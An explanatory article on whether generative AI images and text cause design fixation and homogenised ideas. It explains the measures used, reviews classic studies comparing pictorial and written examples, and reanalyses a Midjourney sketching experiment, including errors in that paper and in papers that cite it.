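# Fixation in AI-assisted ideation, and how generated images and text differ in their effect

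## What do fixation and narrowed exploration mean, and how are they measured?

In the psychology of design, fixation means sticking to an example, a first idea or a familiar solution in a way that limits the ideas that follow. Researchers have studied it since the early 1990s, mostly by showing people a sample solution and checking how much of it appears in their own designs. People now ask generative AI for pictures and text while they are still looking for ideas, and each result is another example they see.

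*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case of fixation from an experiment in May 2023. Participants had twenty minutes to sketch as many different avatars as they could for a kind and intelligent chatbot, and the brief included a drawing of a robot for reference. One participant typed "goddess" into Midjourney, which generates images from text, then drew a woman's face much like those on the screen and varied it, ending with three sketches of nearly the same face. Another participant said of the generated images, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it". *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) describes the same narrowing in people who design health apps with a generative system: once an interface is on the screen, they respond to it instead of exploring the open problem.

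### Terms

Ideation is the stage of creative work in which people generate ideas, before they choose and refine one. It relies on divergent thinking, or producing many different answers to an open question. An image generator such as Midjourney turns a written description into a picture. It typically does this by refining random noise over many steps, so the same description yields a new picture each time. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, produces text piece by piece, each time predicting what is likely to come next.

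Modality is the form of a suggestion, here words or pictures. Some papers use the word for the form of the user's request instead. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026), for example, compares typed requests with sketched ones, and its tool answers both with a picture. Fidelity is how detailed and finished a representation looks, from a few pencil lines (low) to a photorealistic rendering (high). The design tool in *Inkspire* (2025) shows AI images in a lower resolution, on the theory that highly finished ones encourage fixation. Modality and fidelity are easy to confuse in practice, since image generators tend to return polished pictures. An experiment that compares a polished rendering with a one-line text suggestion changes both at once.

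### Three kinds of fixation

Jansson and Smith called design fixation a "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts", and many later studies replicated or adapted their 1991 experiments. Researchers later applied the term to so many situations that Youmans and Arciszewski, in *Design fixation* (2014), thought its breadth might be undermining research and proposed dividing it into types.

In unconscious adherence, a designer carries over features of earlier designs or examples without noticing, even ones that do not suit the task. In conscious blocking, the designer knows of other directions but dismisses them, perhaps out of commitment to the project's current course. Intentional resistance is a deliberate decision against new concepts, as when a company's research department keeps to solutions within its established expertise.

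Design experiments usually describe fixation as unconscious adherence to an example, but measure it by how much people copy. Someone who deliberately copies and tweaks an example can produce the same drawing as someone who copies it without realizing, so counting shared features can't tell them apart. A high score shows that people stayed close to an example, but researchers have to interview them or guess to explain why.

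### Measures made by hand

The standard measure of fixation compares each design with a checklist of the example's features:

**Fixation score = features copied from the example ÷ features in the example**

The robot in the chatbot experiment had 14 such features, and two raters who did not know the study's aims checked every sketch for them. A sketch with seven of the 14 scores 0.5.

This score measures likeness only to the example the experimenter chose. The "goddess" sketches share little with the robot beyond eyes, a mouth and ears. If those are the only shared features, the score is 3/14, or about 0.21, even though the participant was clearly fixated on a face. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this shift of fixation from the original example to the AI's output "fixation displacement". To detect it, raters would have to count features copied from the generated images as well, or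 measure how much each participant's sketches differ from one another.

Narrowed exploration concerns that second comparison, and researchers describe it with three further numbers. Fluency is the number of ideas a person produces, here the number of sketches in twenty minutes. Ten versions of one face count as ten ideas, so fluency alone is a poor measure of range.

Variety is how many different kinds of idea one person produces. Raters first sort everybody's ideas into clusters of similar ones. In the chatbot experiment they sorted 277 sketches into 83 clusters, going by such things as body, limbs, shape and accessories. Then, for each person:

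**Variety = (clusters that the person's ideas cover − 1) ÷ (all clusters − 1)**

Subtracting 1 from both counts makes the score 0 for someone whose sketches all fall in one cluster and 1 for someone who covers every cluster. Scores near 1 are rare in a large pool. For example, a person whose sketches fall into five of the 83 clusters scores 4/82, or about 0.05. Raw scores from different studies therefore can't be usefully compared. Variety also depends on fluency, because nobody can cover more clusters than they have ideas, and a person who draws one sketch scores 0 however unusual it is. When variety falls, the analyst has to check whether people explored less widely or only drew fewer sketches.

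Originality is how rarely other people have the same kind of idea:

**Originality = 1 − (other people with an idea in the same cluster ÷ all other people)**

In a study of 60 participants, an idea scores 1 − 6/59, or about 0.90, if six of the other 59 people had ideas in the same cluster. The score compares the idea only with those of other participants, so it doesn't measure whether the idea is new to the world. It also depends on how finely the raters sort. Every robot looks unoriginal if they put all robots into one cluster, whereas giving each sketch its own cluster makes every score 1.

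These measures need not change together. In a 2026 study by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, nine design students tended to produce more ideas when they prompted the AI with sketches instead of typed text, but the evidence on variety, originality and quality was inconclusive. The sample was very small, but the result illustrates why readers learn little from a study that reports only the number of ideas.

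Homogenisation is growing similarity between the works or ideas of different people. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) describes it as reduced diversity of meanings across users, which can occur even while each person's creativity improves. In the cluster measures, it appears as low originality throughout a group.

### Embedding distance

Sorting by hand is feasible for a few hundred sketches. For larger collections researchers use embeddings. A trained model converts each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Other models do the same for pictures. The usual comparison between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

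**Similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|), and distance = 1 − similarity**

Vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0, and perpendicular ones a distance of 1.

To measure how alike the ideas in a pool are, researchers average their vectors and calculate how close each idea is to that average, called the centroid. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) collected short metaphors from 644 writers and compared each metaphor with the average of all the others on the same topic in the same experimental condition. A higher mean similarity indicates that the metaphors are more alike.

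The average can also be taken over one person's ideas, so that the distance measures that person's range. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) calculated both distances in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*. Their 33 participants did some tasks with ChatGPT and others with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice for artists. Ideas were closer to the average of the whole group with ChatGPT (0.24) than with the cards (0.28), but their distance from each person's own average hardly differed (0.65 against 0.66). Different people's ideas were therefore more alike with ChatGPT, with no visible loss of range in any one person.

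Counting by hand gave a different result for the same ideas. ChatGPT users covered more categories on average (8.6 against 6.8), but the number of ideas that nobody else had did not detectably change. The embeddings showed a change between people but not within each person's ideas, while the hand count showed the opposite. The sample was so small that failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Still, it is uncomfortable that the choice of measure alone can decide which effect a study reports.

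Embedding-based similarity doesn't always match human judgment. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve people with engineering experience which of two variants of each product idea was closer to the original. On these deliberately hard cases, whole-text embeddings agreed with the majority 51 to 52% of the time, about chance, while a method that first splits each idea into purpose, mechanism and implementation agreed 87% of the time. When both variants had a new implementation but only one kept the mechanism, a standard embedding agreed with the participants 94% of the time. When both kept the mechanism and only one changed the implementation, agreement fell to 3%.

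This failure is a problem for the study of fixation. Two proposals for cleaning laundry, one with pressurised carbon dioxide and one with near-critical water, use the same principle, and experts group them together. A designer who is stuck on that principle but keeps changing the fluid may appear to be exploring widely when their ideas are compared using embeddings.

Similar wording can also make different ideas look alike. In one of Dong and Yakura's conditions, people invented their own metaphors and the AI only suggested explanations for them. The metaphors alone were about as diverse as those of people who worked without AI. When the researchers embedded each metaphor together with its explanation, the pool looked significantly more uniform. The AI had made the prose more alike, and a single vector reflects both the prose and the idea. Averaging over hundreds of texts can offset much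 of the random error, but not this error, because it falls mainly on the group that used AI.

### Three people with five ideas each

An invented example shows that fixation and homogenisation can each occur without the other. Three people each sketch five avatars. In case A, the first draws five robots, the second five cats and the third five clouds. In case B, each person draws one robot, one cat, one cloud, one tree and one lamp. The distances in the table are calculated as if all sketches of one kind had the same vector and sketches of different kinds had perpendicular vectors.

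| | Case A: one kind per person | Case B: the same five kinds for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5 | 5 |
| Clusters in the pool | 3 | 5 |
| Variety of each person | (1 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0 | (5 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 1 |
| Originality of each idea | 1 − 0/2 = 1 | 1 − 2/2 = 0 |
| Distance from the person's own average | 0 | 0.55 |
| Distance from everyone's average | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Everyone in case A is stuck but no two people share an idea, whereas nobody in case B is stuck but the three people's ideas are interchangeable. A tool could push its users towards either state, so evidence that AI narrows each person's ideas does not establish that it makes different people's ideas alike, or vice versa.

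The last row can mislead if read without the row above it. Distance from everyone's average is greater in case B, even though homogenisation there is complete, because this distance combines the spread within each person with the differences between people. In case B the group as a whole is no more spread out than any single member, so the members are interchangeable. In Anderson and colleagues' data, the personal distances stayed nearly constant, so the drop in the group distance points to people converging.

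### Why a creativity rating measures neither

In many studies, judges rate how creative a single finished work is. These ratings cannot measure fixation or homogenisation. Fixation concerns how the work relates to an example, or to the other ideas the same person had or failed to have, and homogenisation concerns how it relates to other people's works. For example, a judge who sees one drawing of a cat cannot tell whether the same person drew four more cats, or whether everyone else drew a cat too.

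Ideas can receive higher ratings individually while becoming less diverse as a set. Dong and Yakura had 351 evaluators score the metaphors on scales from 0 to 100, without telling them which writers had used AI. Native English speakers who saw five suggestions from the language model GPT-4o before writing scored about 5 points higher on novelty and surprise than those who worked alone, and about 3 points higher on aptness and explanation. But their metaphors were also more similar to the rest of the pool, with a mean similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.42 for those who worked alone.

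Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, found a similar split in earlier experiments by Lee and Chung, where each participant submitted one idea for outside raters to score. ChatGPT could make individual ideas more creative, but when participants were asked to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts. This figure comes from *New in Nature*, an announcement by the Mack Institute, the authors' own research centre at the Wharton School.

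Researchers can test for homogenisation by comparing one work from each person, but a single work doesn't show how varied that person's ideas are. Anderson and colleagues raise this point about earlier writing experiments, which collected one essay or story per participant. The texts had become more alike, but the design could not show whether individual writers had also narrowed their range.

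## Why might a picture hold an idea in place more than a sentence does?

Psychologists and design researchers had studied how people respond to example designs for about thirty years before generative models could produce them. Their experiments establish fairly well that an example can shape the ideas people have after seeing it. The evidence that a picture does this more than a sentence is much weaker, because most of the experiments used drawings without a written version for comparison.

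### Experiments with drawn examples

In four experiments published in 1991, Jansson and Smith asked senior mechanical engineering students, and in one case professional engineers, to design things such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. One group received only the problem, while the other also saw a picture of an existing solution. The groups produced similar numbers of designs, but the second group's designs were more like the picture. The pictured devices had deliberate faults, and participants reproduced these too, even when the instructions ruled out a particular feature. People who saw the example measuring cup, which had no overflow device, also tended to leave one out of their own designs, according to *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993).

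An engineer might stay with an example only because another workable solution is hard to find. Smith and colleagues therefore chose tasks in which the designs didn't have to work. They gave psychology students twenty minutes to draw as many new toys as they could, and another twenty to draw creatures from an imaginary planet. In the first experiment, 50 of the 94 students saw three examples for 90 seconds before each task, and the experimenters removed the examples before the students began drawing. The example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail. The example toys all used a ball and electronics and required a lot of physical activity.

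For each of the three features, the researchers calculated the share of a student's designs that had it, then averaged the shares. For creatures, the average was 0.24 among students who had seen examples and 0.11 among those who hadn't. For toys, the averages were 0.35 and 0.22. The examples changed what the students drew but not how many designs they drew, which was about three per task in both groups.

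A second experiment, with 91 students, put a 23-minute gap between some of the examples and the related task. For creatures, the difference between students with and without examples was 0.23 when they drew immediately and 0.16 after the gap. That decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

The third experiment tested whether the students copied because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. It divided 80 students into four groups of 20, all drawing creatures:

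| Group | Share of creatures with a tail | Average over the three features |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Examples only | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Examples, with a request for ideas as different as possible | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Examples, with a request for similar ideas | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Asking students for different ideas and warning them that such examples restrict creativity did not reduce copying. These students gave more than half of their creatures a tail, although their overall copying score was not reliably higher than that of students who saw the examples without a warning. Students copied more when asked for similar ideas, which suggests that the others had not already been trying to conform. Smith and colleagues conclude that the copying was unintentional. In this experiment, though, the basic difference between the first two groups was only marginal.

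Chrysikou and Weisberg, in *Following the wrong footsteps* (2005), found by contrast that a warning reduced fixation. They gave design problems to people without design training and showed some of them a picture of a flawed example. Participants explained their thinking aloud in one experiment, and 60 participants worked silently in another. People who saw the picture used more of the example's elements, and had more flaws in their designs, than people who saw no example. Instructions to avoid the example's elements reduced this effect. Perhaps people find it easier to avoid a known fault than a harmless feature such as a tail. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jansson and Smith's participants repeated features that the instructions had explicitly excluded.

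*Fixation Effects* (1993) reports that attempts to replicate the fixation effect were largely unsuccessful, and that apparent fixation was sometimes closely related to how familiar people already were with existing designs. *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a study of sixteen mechanical engineering students, considers the related possibility that an example may contain solutions people were likely to produce anyway. A raw count of features shared with the example therefore means little without a baseline from a group that saw no example.

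### Pictures against words

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a picture. Smith and colleagues' drawings came with labels and a line of description (for example, that a creature was soft and made no noise when it walked). To compare pictures with text, researchers have to show some people an example as a picture and give others the same example in words.

*Idea Fixation in Design* (Cardoso and Badke-Schaub, 2009) compared the effects of a picture and a written description on 24 master's students of industrial design. The students had an hour to sketch devices for taking a book from a shelf above their reach. Eight saw a picture of a reacher, a tube with a handle at one end and gripping fingers at the other. Eight read a description of the same device, and eight received only the brief. The researchers checked every sketch for four features: a hand tool, an extension of the arm,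 mechanical clamps, and a tube or pole.

| Average per person | Brief only | Picture | Written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 7.0 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Ideas with a hand tool | 1.9 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Ideas that extend the arm | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Ideas with clamps | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Ideas with a tube or pole | 1.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

The picture group repeated significantly more features than either of the other groups, while the readers hardly differed from students who had seen no example. The reacher was a poor solution, because its thick fingers would not fit between tightly packed books. Even so, the picture group drew 15 devices that clamp books in the same way, compared with five in each of the other groups.

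These totals exaggerate the difference somewhat because people who saw the picture also had more ideas, and so more chances to repeat a feature. On average, each idea contained about 1.4 of the four features in the picture group, 0.9 among students with only the brief, and 0.6 among the readers. The picture group's average is one and a half times that of the brief-only students, whereas its total was two and a half times theirs. Two of the features, the arm extension and the pole, also usually appeared together.

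A more serious problem is that some students in the written group avoided the text. One explained, "it limits your ideas, so I didn't read it". Cardoso and Badke-Schaub suggest that people can glance at a picture repeatedly, whereas a description takes time and effort to read and understand. The result might reflect how easy a paragraph is to skip more than how words and pictures affect the imagination. This matters for AI because someone who asks a chatbot for ideas will probably read the answer.

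*Give design a break* describes another experiment in which industrial design students saw an example as a picture or as a written description, and here both groups became fixated. It is plausible that words generally cause less fixation than pictures, but this is not established, because the results are inconsistent and some groups had only eight people.

In *Functional Fixedness in Creative Thinking Tasks Depends on Stimulus Modality* (2016), Chrysikou, Motyka and colleagues compared words and pictures in a test of functional fixedness, the difficulty of seeing any use for an object except its normal one. They showed 63 students everyday objects as names, black-and-white pictures or both, and gave them nine seconds per object to say a use aloud. Depending on the block, students had to name the most common use, another fairly common one, or one they had hardly ever seen. For a paper tissue,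 these might be wiping one's nose, wiping up a spill and stuffing a box.

The form of the prompt made little difference when the students named common uses. When they had to find uncommon ones, about 26% of the answers from students who saw pictures were still typical uses, compared with 17% from those who read names and 19% from those who had both. Surprisingly, students who saw pictures also relied less on an object's visible properties, such as its shape and material. Uses based on these properties, like wearing a bowl as a hat or burning a chair as firewood, made up 31% of their answers, compared with 40% for students who read names.

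Chrysikou and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people's memory closely links an object's look to the actions they perform with it, so a picture of a chair brings sitting to mind more strongly than the word does. The other is that a picture shows one particular chair, usually a typical one, while the word lets one person think of a deckchair and another of a throne. If the second explanation is right, a picture should also make different people's ideas more alike than a word would.

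The size of the effect is uncertain. The effect was clear when the researchers classified each student by the kind of answer that made up most of their responses, but an analysis of the full percentages did not reliably show that modality changed the mix of answers. The pictures also showed the objects themselves, whereas a design example shows a possible answer. The experiment is therefore about how people escape an object's normal use, and is only indirect evidence about copying.

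### What a picture has to specify

Cardoso and Badke-Schaub describe pictures as more concrete than text, and text as leaving more room for interpretation. Suppose a designer could start from the phrase "a friendly chair for a child", a quick pencil sketch of one, or a finished rendering that an image generator might return for the same words.

| | Sentence | Rough sketch | Finished rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
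| Purpose | for a child | unclear without a scale | suggested by the size and the room |
| Character | friendly | suggested by rounded lines | suggested by a bear's face |
| Shape | open | four legs and a round back | four short legs and a round back with ears |
| Colour | open | open | yellow |
| Material | open | open | glossy plastic |
| Viewpoint | none | from the front | from the front and slightly above |
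| Surroundings | open | open | a nursery with a white rug |

Any drawing of a chair has to give it an outline. A pencil sketch can leave out colour and material, but a photorealistic rendering has to show both, even if the person who asked for it had no opinion about either. The designer therefore never chose most of the details in the last column, but they may still feel like part of the idea, and the designer can copy any of them.

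The sentence states that the chair should be friendly, which the rendering only suggests. A designer who reads the sentence still has to ask what makes a chair friendly. It could be that the chair rocks, that it has room for a parent, or that a three-year-old can move it alone. In the rendering, friendliness is already shown as a pair of ears. A designer who works from the picture may go on to try rabbit ears and cat ears without asking what else could make a chair friendly.

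Pictures may hold ideas in place more than sentences do because they usually give more detail, but a sentence can be detailed too. "A yellow plastic chair with four short legs and a bear's face" rules out most of what a rendering of that chair would rule out. If detail causes fixation, a chatbot's long description of a single concept should cause more of it than a one-line suggestion does, and an abstract image should cause less than a photorealistic one.

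Words can also influence ideas without supplying any features to copy. Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed people example creatures whose shared features all suggested hostility. The participants then gave their own creatures hostile features that none of the examples had. Unscrambling sentences related to hostility had a similar effect, without any pictures. A chatbot that proposes a "friendly" chair could likewise steer everyone towards cuteness, which the standard fixation score would not detect if no two of the chairs shared a part.

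### Blocked memories

Smith and colleagues explain fixation through memory. People build new ideas partly from things they already know, and an example they have just seen comes to mind so easily that it gets in the way of other ideas. The same thing happens in recall tests. When people learn a list of words and the experimenter then gives them some of the words as hints, they remember fewer of the others than they would without hints, because the hinted words keep coming to mind instead.

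Word puzzles show a similar effect. In earlier experiments by Smith and Blankenship, people had to find one word that goes with "apple", "house" and "family" (the answer is "tree"). People who had just studied the pairs apple-pie, house-warming and family-secret did worse, because "pie", "warming" and "secret" came to mind first.

The blocking material in both cases was words, so this account gives no reason to expect text to be free of the effect. It predicts that any specific suggestion from an AI, whether text or image, can block other ideas, and most strongly when the user hasn't yet thought of any. Several suggestions with something in common may be worse than one. The three example creatures shared their legs, antennae and tails, much as the images a generator returns for a single prompt are likely to share a style and a subject.

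The source of the example may not matter much either. In earlier work by Ward, people who said they had started from a particular Earth animal drew less innovative creatures than other participants did. The first group may have been less inventive to begin with, which is why Smith and colleagues assigned examples at random. But in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, Smith also argues that first ideas can narrow later ones even when someone offers them only to get the process going. On this view, the fair comparison for an AI suggestion is with whatever the user would have thought of first, since that idea would have blocked others too.

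### Better memory for pictures

People generally remember pictures better than words, so blocking would be stronger with pictures. Psychologists call this memory advantage the picture-superiority effect. In *Sketching with generative AI* (2025), Liu, Kay and colleagues compare AI text and AI images as prompts for sketching, and trace one explanation of the effect to Allan Paivio's dual-coding theory. Someone who sees a picture of a dove tends to name it silently as well, and so stores both an image and a word, which gives them two ways to recall it. Someone who reads "dove" is less likely to imagine the bird, and may store only the word.

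Liu and colleagues point out that people's better memory for pictures may hinder creative work by tying new ideas to a conventional form. The link from memory to fixation is an inference, though. People may also use a clear memory of an example to check that they aren't copying it.

Memory should matter most once the example is out of sight. Smith and colleagues removed their examples before anyone started drawing, but an AI image often stays on the screen, so the user doesn't need to remember it. The theory therefore predicts that images and text will differ most after the user closes the tool or returns to the problem the next day. The experiment with the 23-minute gap can't test this prediction because all of its examples were drawings.

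### Finish and ambiguity

Earlier research has linked a picture's fidelity, or how finished it looks, to the strength of fixation, according to Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues. Fidelity could matter for more than one reason, but none of the experiments described above showed people the same design at two levels of finish, so they can't separate those reasons.

A polished image may discourage change because it looks as if someone has already made the decisions. A designer who sees a finished rendering of the plastic bear chair in its nursery may suggest a different yellow, when a pencil sketch would have led them to ask whether it should be a chair at all. This impression is misleading with a generated image, since the rendering may have taken less effort than the sketch.

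A rough sketch can also suggest things that the person who drew it didn't intend. Two arcs on top of a chair's back might be ears, but they could equally be handles for carrying it or the tops of two backrests on a seat for two. A designer may draw ears and notice the handles a minute later. In the rendering, the arcs sit above a bear's face, so they can only be ears.

These two explanations lead to different predictions. If people hold back because an image looks final, telling them it is a quick draft should help. If the problem is lost ambiguity, the label should make no difference, because the ears still look like ears. Only a less definite picture would help. The blurred images in *Inkspire* reduce both finish and detail, so a benefit from them would fit either explanation.

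The third possibility is that people match the level of detail in what they see. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) noted that people who see an example often produce fewer ideas, which researchers usually attribute to fixation. They suspected that a detailed example also prompts people to draw their own ideas in more detail, which takes time. To check, they reanalysed data from three earlier experiments. In one, 55 first-year engineering students had ten minutes to come up with ways to keep children from needing a bigger bicycle each time they outgrew one. About half first saw an annotated sketch of a modular bicycle.

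In two of the three experiments, people who saw no example recorded more ideas, including more in text only, while those who saw one elaborated their ideas further. The bicycle sketch came with an instruction to present ideas in the same way, so some of the matching came from following that instruction. Vasconcelos and colleagues still give a good reason to doubt that a drop in the number of ideas shows fixation. People who have just seen polished AI images may produce fewer sketches because they draw each one more carefully, even if their range of ideas hasn't shrunk.

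### When examples help

An example can also give people something to build on. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined 43 design studies in a meta-analysis, *Fixation or inspiration?*. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories, as the theory of fixation predicts, but their ideas were also more novel. Solutions that copied more from the examples tended to be of higher quality, which makes sense if the examples were mostly decent designs.

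Sio and colleagues interpret this as a change in how people search. People who see an example explore a smaller area more deeply, while those without one move between different parts of the problem. If that smaller area is far from the usual solutions, they may find ideas that nobody else has. The benefits were greater with fewer and less common examples, and greatest with a single uncommon one.

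Results vary widely around the average. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments that follow a similar approach, identifies 14 properties of the examples or the design process that researchers have varied, and finds great differences in methods and results. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, argue that some types of examples restrict ideas while others can stimulate them. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Formulating or Fixating*, find that the effect of examples on problem solving also depends on the interface that presents them.

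The meta-analysis suggests that one unusual AI suggestion should help more than a page of ordinary ones. It also makes the effects of images and text harder to compare. If an image generator returns a typical chair and a language model proposes one that hangs from a tree, people may do better with the text because the idea is less common, and a picture of the hanging chair might have helped them just as much.

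## Does sketching with an image generator at hand increase fixation?

Papers that warn about fixation from image generators often cite the chatbot-avatar experiment that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues ran in May 2023. Participants who sketched with Midjourney at hand copied more of the example robot than those who worked without help. But participants who searched Google Images copied almost as much, so the extra copying may come more from looking at pictures than from using AI.

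### The experiment

Sixty students from fields including business, engineering and the arts took part. All had some experience of visual design, but few had worked in the industry. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups of 20. One group had only paper, pens and pencils. The second could also search Google Images on a laptop, and the third could use Midjourney V4, the default version at the time, which returned four images for each typed prompt.

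Everyone had 20 minutes and the same brief, which described the chatbot as kind, loving, caring and intelligent and included the drawing of the robot with its 14 features.

All three groups saw the robot, so the experiment tests whether a tool helps people move away from an example or keeps them close to it, but it can't show how much the robot influenced them. Some of the resemblance to the robot would have arisen anyway, because most cute characters have eyes and a mouth.

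### Estimates

The researchers compared the group using each tool with the group that had none. The table gives their estimates with 89% intervals in brackets. According to the statistical model, the true effect has an 89% chance of lying within the interval. If the interval includes zero, it is unclear from the data whether the tool had any effect.

| Effect compared with no support | Google Images | Midjourney |
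|---|---|---|
| Fixation | 0.27 (0.05 to 0.48) | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) |
| Fluency | −0.49 (−0.88 to −0.10) | −0.21 (−0.66 to 0.26) |
| Fluency per minute of sketching | −0.22 (−0.63 to 0.17) | 0.10 (−0.39 to 0.58) |
| Variety | −0.39 (−0.84 to 0.06) | −0.29 (−0.74 to 0.17) |
| Variety for an equal number of sketches | 0.02 (−0.38 to 0.42) | −0.15 (−0.53 to 0.23) |
| Originality | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.01) | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.01) |

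The upper end of the image-search interval for variety given here differs from the paper, which prints it as −0.06. The minus sign is probably an error, because the estimate's standard deviation of 0.28 implies an upper end of about +0.06. The paper also puts the odds of a negative effect at about 11 to 1, or 92%, which is too low for an 89% interval to exclude zero.

The fixation estimates are on a probit scale, where each number stands for the share of a bell curve that lies below it. The group without support is at −0.71, which corresponds to 24% of the robot's features. Adding 0.27 for image search gives −0.44, or 33%, and adding 0.32 for AI gives −0.39, or 35%. Similar conversions of the other estimates give these approximate averages:

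| | No support | Google Images | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the robot's features in a sketch | 24% | 33% | 35% |
| Sketches per person | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Kinds of sketch per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Originality | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The row for sketches assumes that the model excluded each person's first sketch. The estimates then match the reported totals of 277 sketches overall and 92 in the AI group.

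### How much of the effect is specific to AI?

On average, sketches from the Midjourney group had about one and a half more of the robot's features than sketches from the group without support. The difference from the image-search group was only about a quarter of a feature.

The paper's Bayes factors can make this gap look larger than it is. The factor is 124 for AI, which the researchers call extreme evidence, and 42 for image search, which they call very strong evidence. These are the odds that each tool increased fixation compared with no tool, equivalent to probabilities of about 99% and 98%. Neither factor compares AI with image search. A rough calculation from the published estimates puts the chance that AI caused more copying than image search at only about 65%.

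Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI led to lower fluency, variety and originality than either image search or no support. Their estimates contradict this for fluency and variety, since the image-search group drew fewer sketches than the AI group and covered slightly fewer kinds. Other papers have repeated the mistake. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of AI's psychological effects, says that designs made with AI were less varied than those made with Google. *FocusGen* (2026) says that image generators produce more fixation, and fewer and less varied ideas, than traditional sources of inspiration.

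AI users drew about one sketch fewer per person than people without support, though this difference is uncertain. This seems to be because they spent part of the 20 minutes typing prompts, waiting and looking at the results. The estimates imply that both tool groups sketched for roughly three quarters as long as people without support. Per minute of sketching, AI users may have drawn slightly more than people without support.

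A faster image generator might not reduce the loss of sketching time. Midjourney did not return images instantly in 2023, but Google did, and its users lost about as much sketching time, perhaps because they kept scrolling and had so many pictures to choose from. The researchers advise people with a short, fixed time for a visual task to spend it sketching instead of looking for inspiration with AI. This makes sense if the goal is more sketches, but it applies at least as strongly to image search.

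The loss of variety is also partly due to participants making fewer sketches. After the researchers adjusted for the number of sketches, the effect of image search disappeared and the effect of AI fell by about half. The remaining AI effect has a 73% chance of being negative, which is weak evidence that AI reduced variety in any other way.

Originality is the only measure that suggests an effect specific to AI. The drop in originality from 0.86 to 0.83 means that an average idea was of the same kind as ideas from about ten of the other 59 participants, instead of about eight. The researchers call the effects on originality negligible, and the difference between AI and image search is only 0.02, about as large as the uncertainty in either estimate.

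Even the clearest result, the increase in fixation, may not be entirely due to copying. The reanalysis by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that people who see detailed pictures draw in more detail. A more detailed character will probably have more of the 14 features, whichever picture inspired it. If this were the main cause, AI users should have drawn fewer sketches per minute. There is no sign that they did, but the interval is too wide to rule out a decrease.

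### Fixation in writing prompts

To find out how the AI group stayed close to the robot, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues examined the group's 117 prompts and interviewed the participants. Each person wrote about six prompts, which averaged three and a half words. Fifty-two prompts (44%) contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring". The most common word was "robot", which appeared 38 times although the brief never used it. Participants may have taken it from the drawing, but the word "chatbot" could also have made them think of robots. Two thirds of the prompts contained a robot-related term or a word from the brief.

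One participant's first prompt was "kind loving caring robot", which combines the brief and the drawing. Some participants said they used the brief's words because they felt stuck when they had to write a prompt. Another participant began with "Intelligent robot" and found that the results looked intelligent but not kind or caring. He then tried "Caring robot" and "Baymax", the name of an inflatable robot in a Disney film, which changed the robot's character but kept the idea of a robot.

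Adding adjectives often made little difference to the images. One participant began with "chatbot", added words such as "intelligent" and "kind" over several rounds, and got similar characters each time. The participant then drew a single sketch, which was also of a robot.

Participants said they had tried to avoid copying the example when they sketched, but their scores did not reflect this. The researchers attribute this to fixation that had already occurred when people wrote their prompts. Someone who ignored the printed robot could still type "cute robot", see four more robots on screen, and draw one of those.

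Some of the fixation that researchers attribute to generated images may come from the prompts. *Inkspire* cites another study in which designers explored little with text-only image generators because they had limited ability to write prompts. If that is the main problem, less polished images won't solve it, because users will still be asking for similar things.

Thirty-nine other prompts moved away from both the brief and the example, with no word from the brief and no robot-related term. The researchers regard thinking beyond the brief as a successful way to avoid fixation, but it didn't guarantee a wide range of ideas. One participant thought of family, typed "family", "mom" and "Mom - young", and drew a woman's face as their only design.

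### Fixation displacement

Of the 468 images Midjourney returned, 206 (44%) showed humanoid robots similar to the example. The researchers also scored the images for the example robot's 14 features and compared them with the sketches that followed. They left out ten sketches that participants had drawn before entering any prompt. In the other 82, participants tended to draw more of the robot's features when the latest images contained more of them (r = 0.56).

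This correlation doesn't prove that the images caused the copying. A participant who already wanted to draw a robot would type "robot", see robots and draw one, even if the images had no influence. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to show people images that don't depend on what they typed.

The correlation also doesn't reflect fixation displacement, because it is based only on the robot's features. Some participants moved away from the robot but became fixated on Midjourney's images instead. One of them, for example, typed "goddess" and drew nearly the same face three times.

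*Fixation by Design*, a Harvard Design Magazine essay about how designers use AI tools, suggests that designers can become fixated without noticing. It argues that they now anchor on whatever the tool generates first, often without clearly deciding to accept it.

Whether displacement is a problem depends on why someone wants to avoid the example. A company that needs a mascot unlike its competitor's may be satisfied with the goddess, even if the designer drew nothing else. Someone who wants to compare many possibilities gains little from having the three faces instead of three robots.

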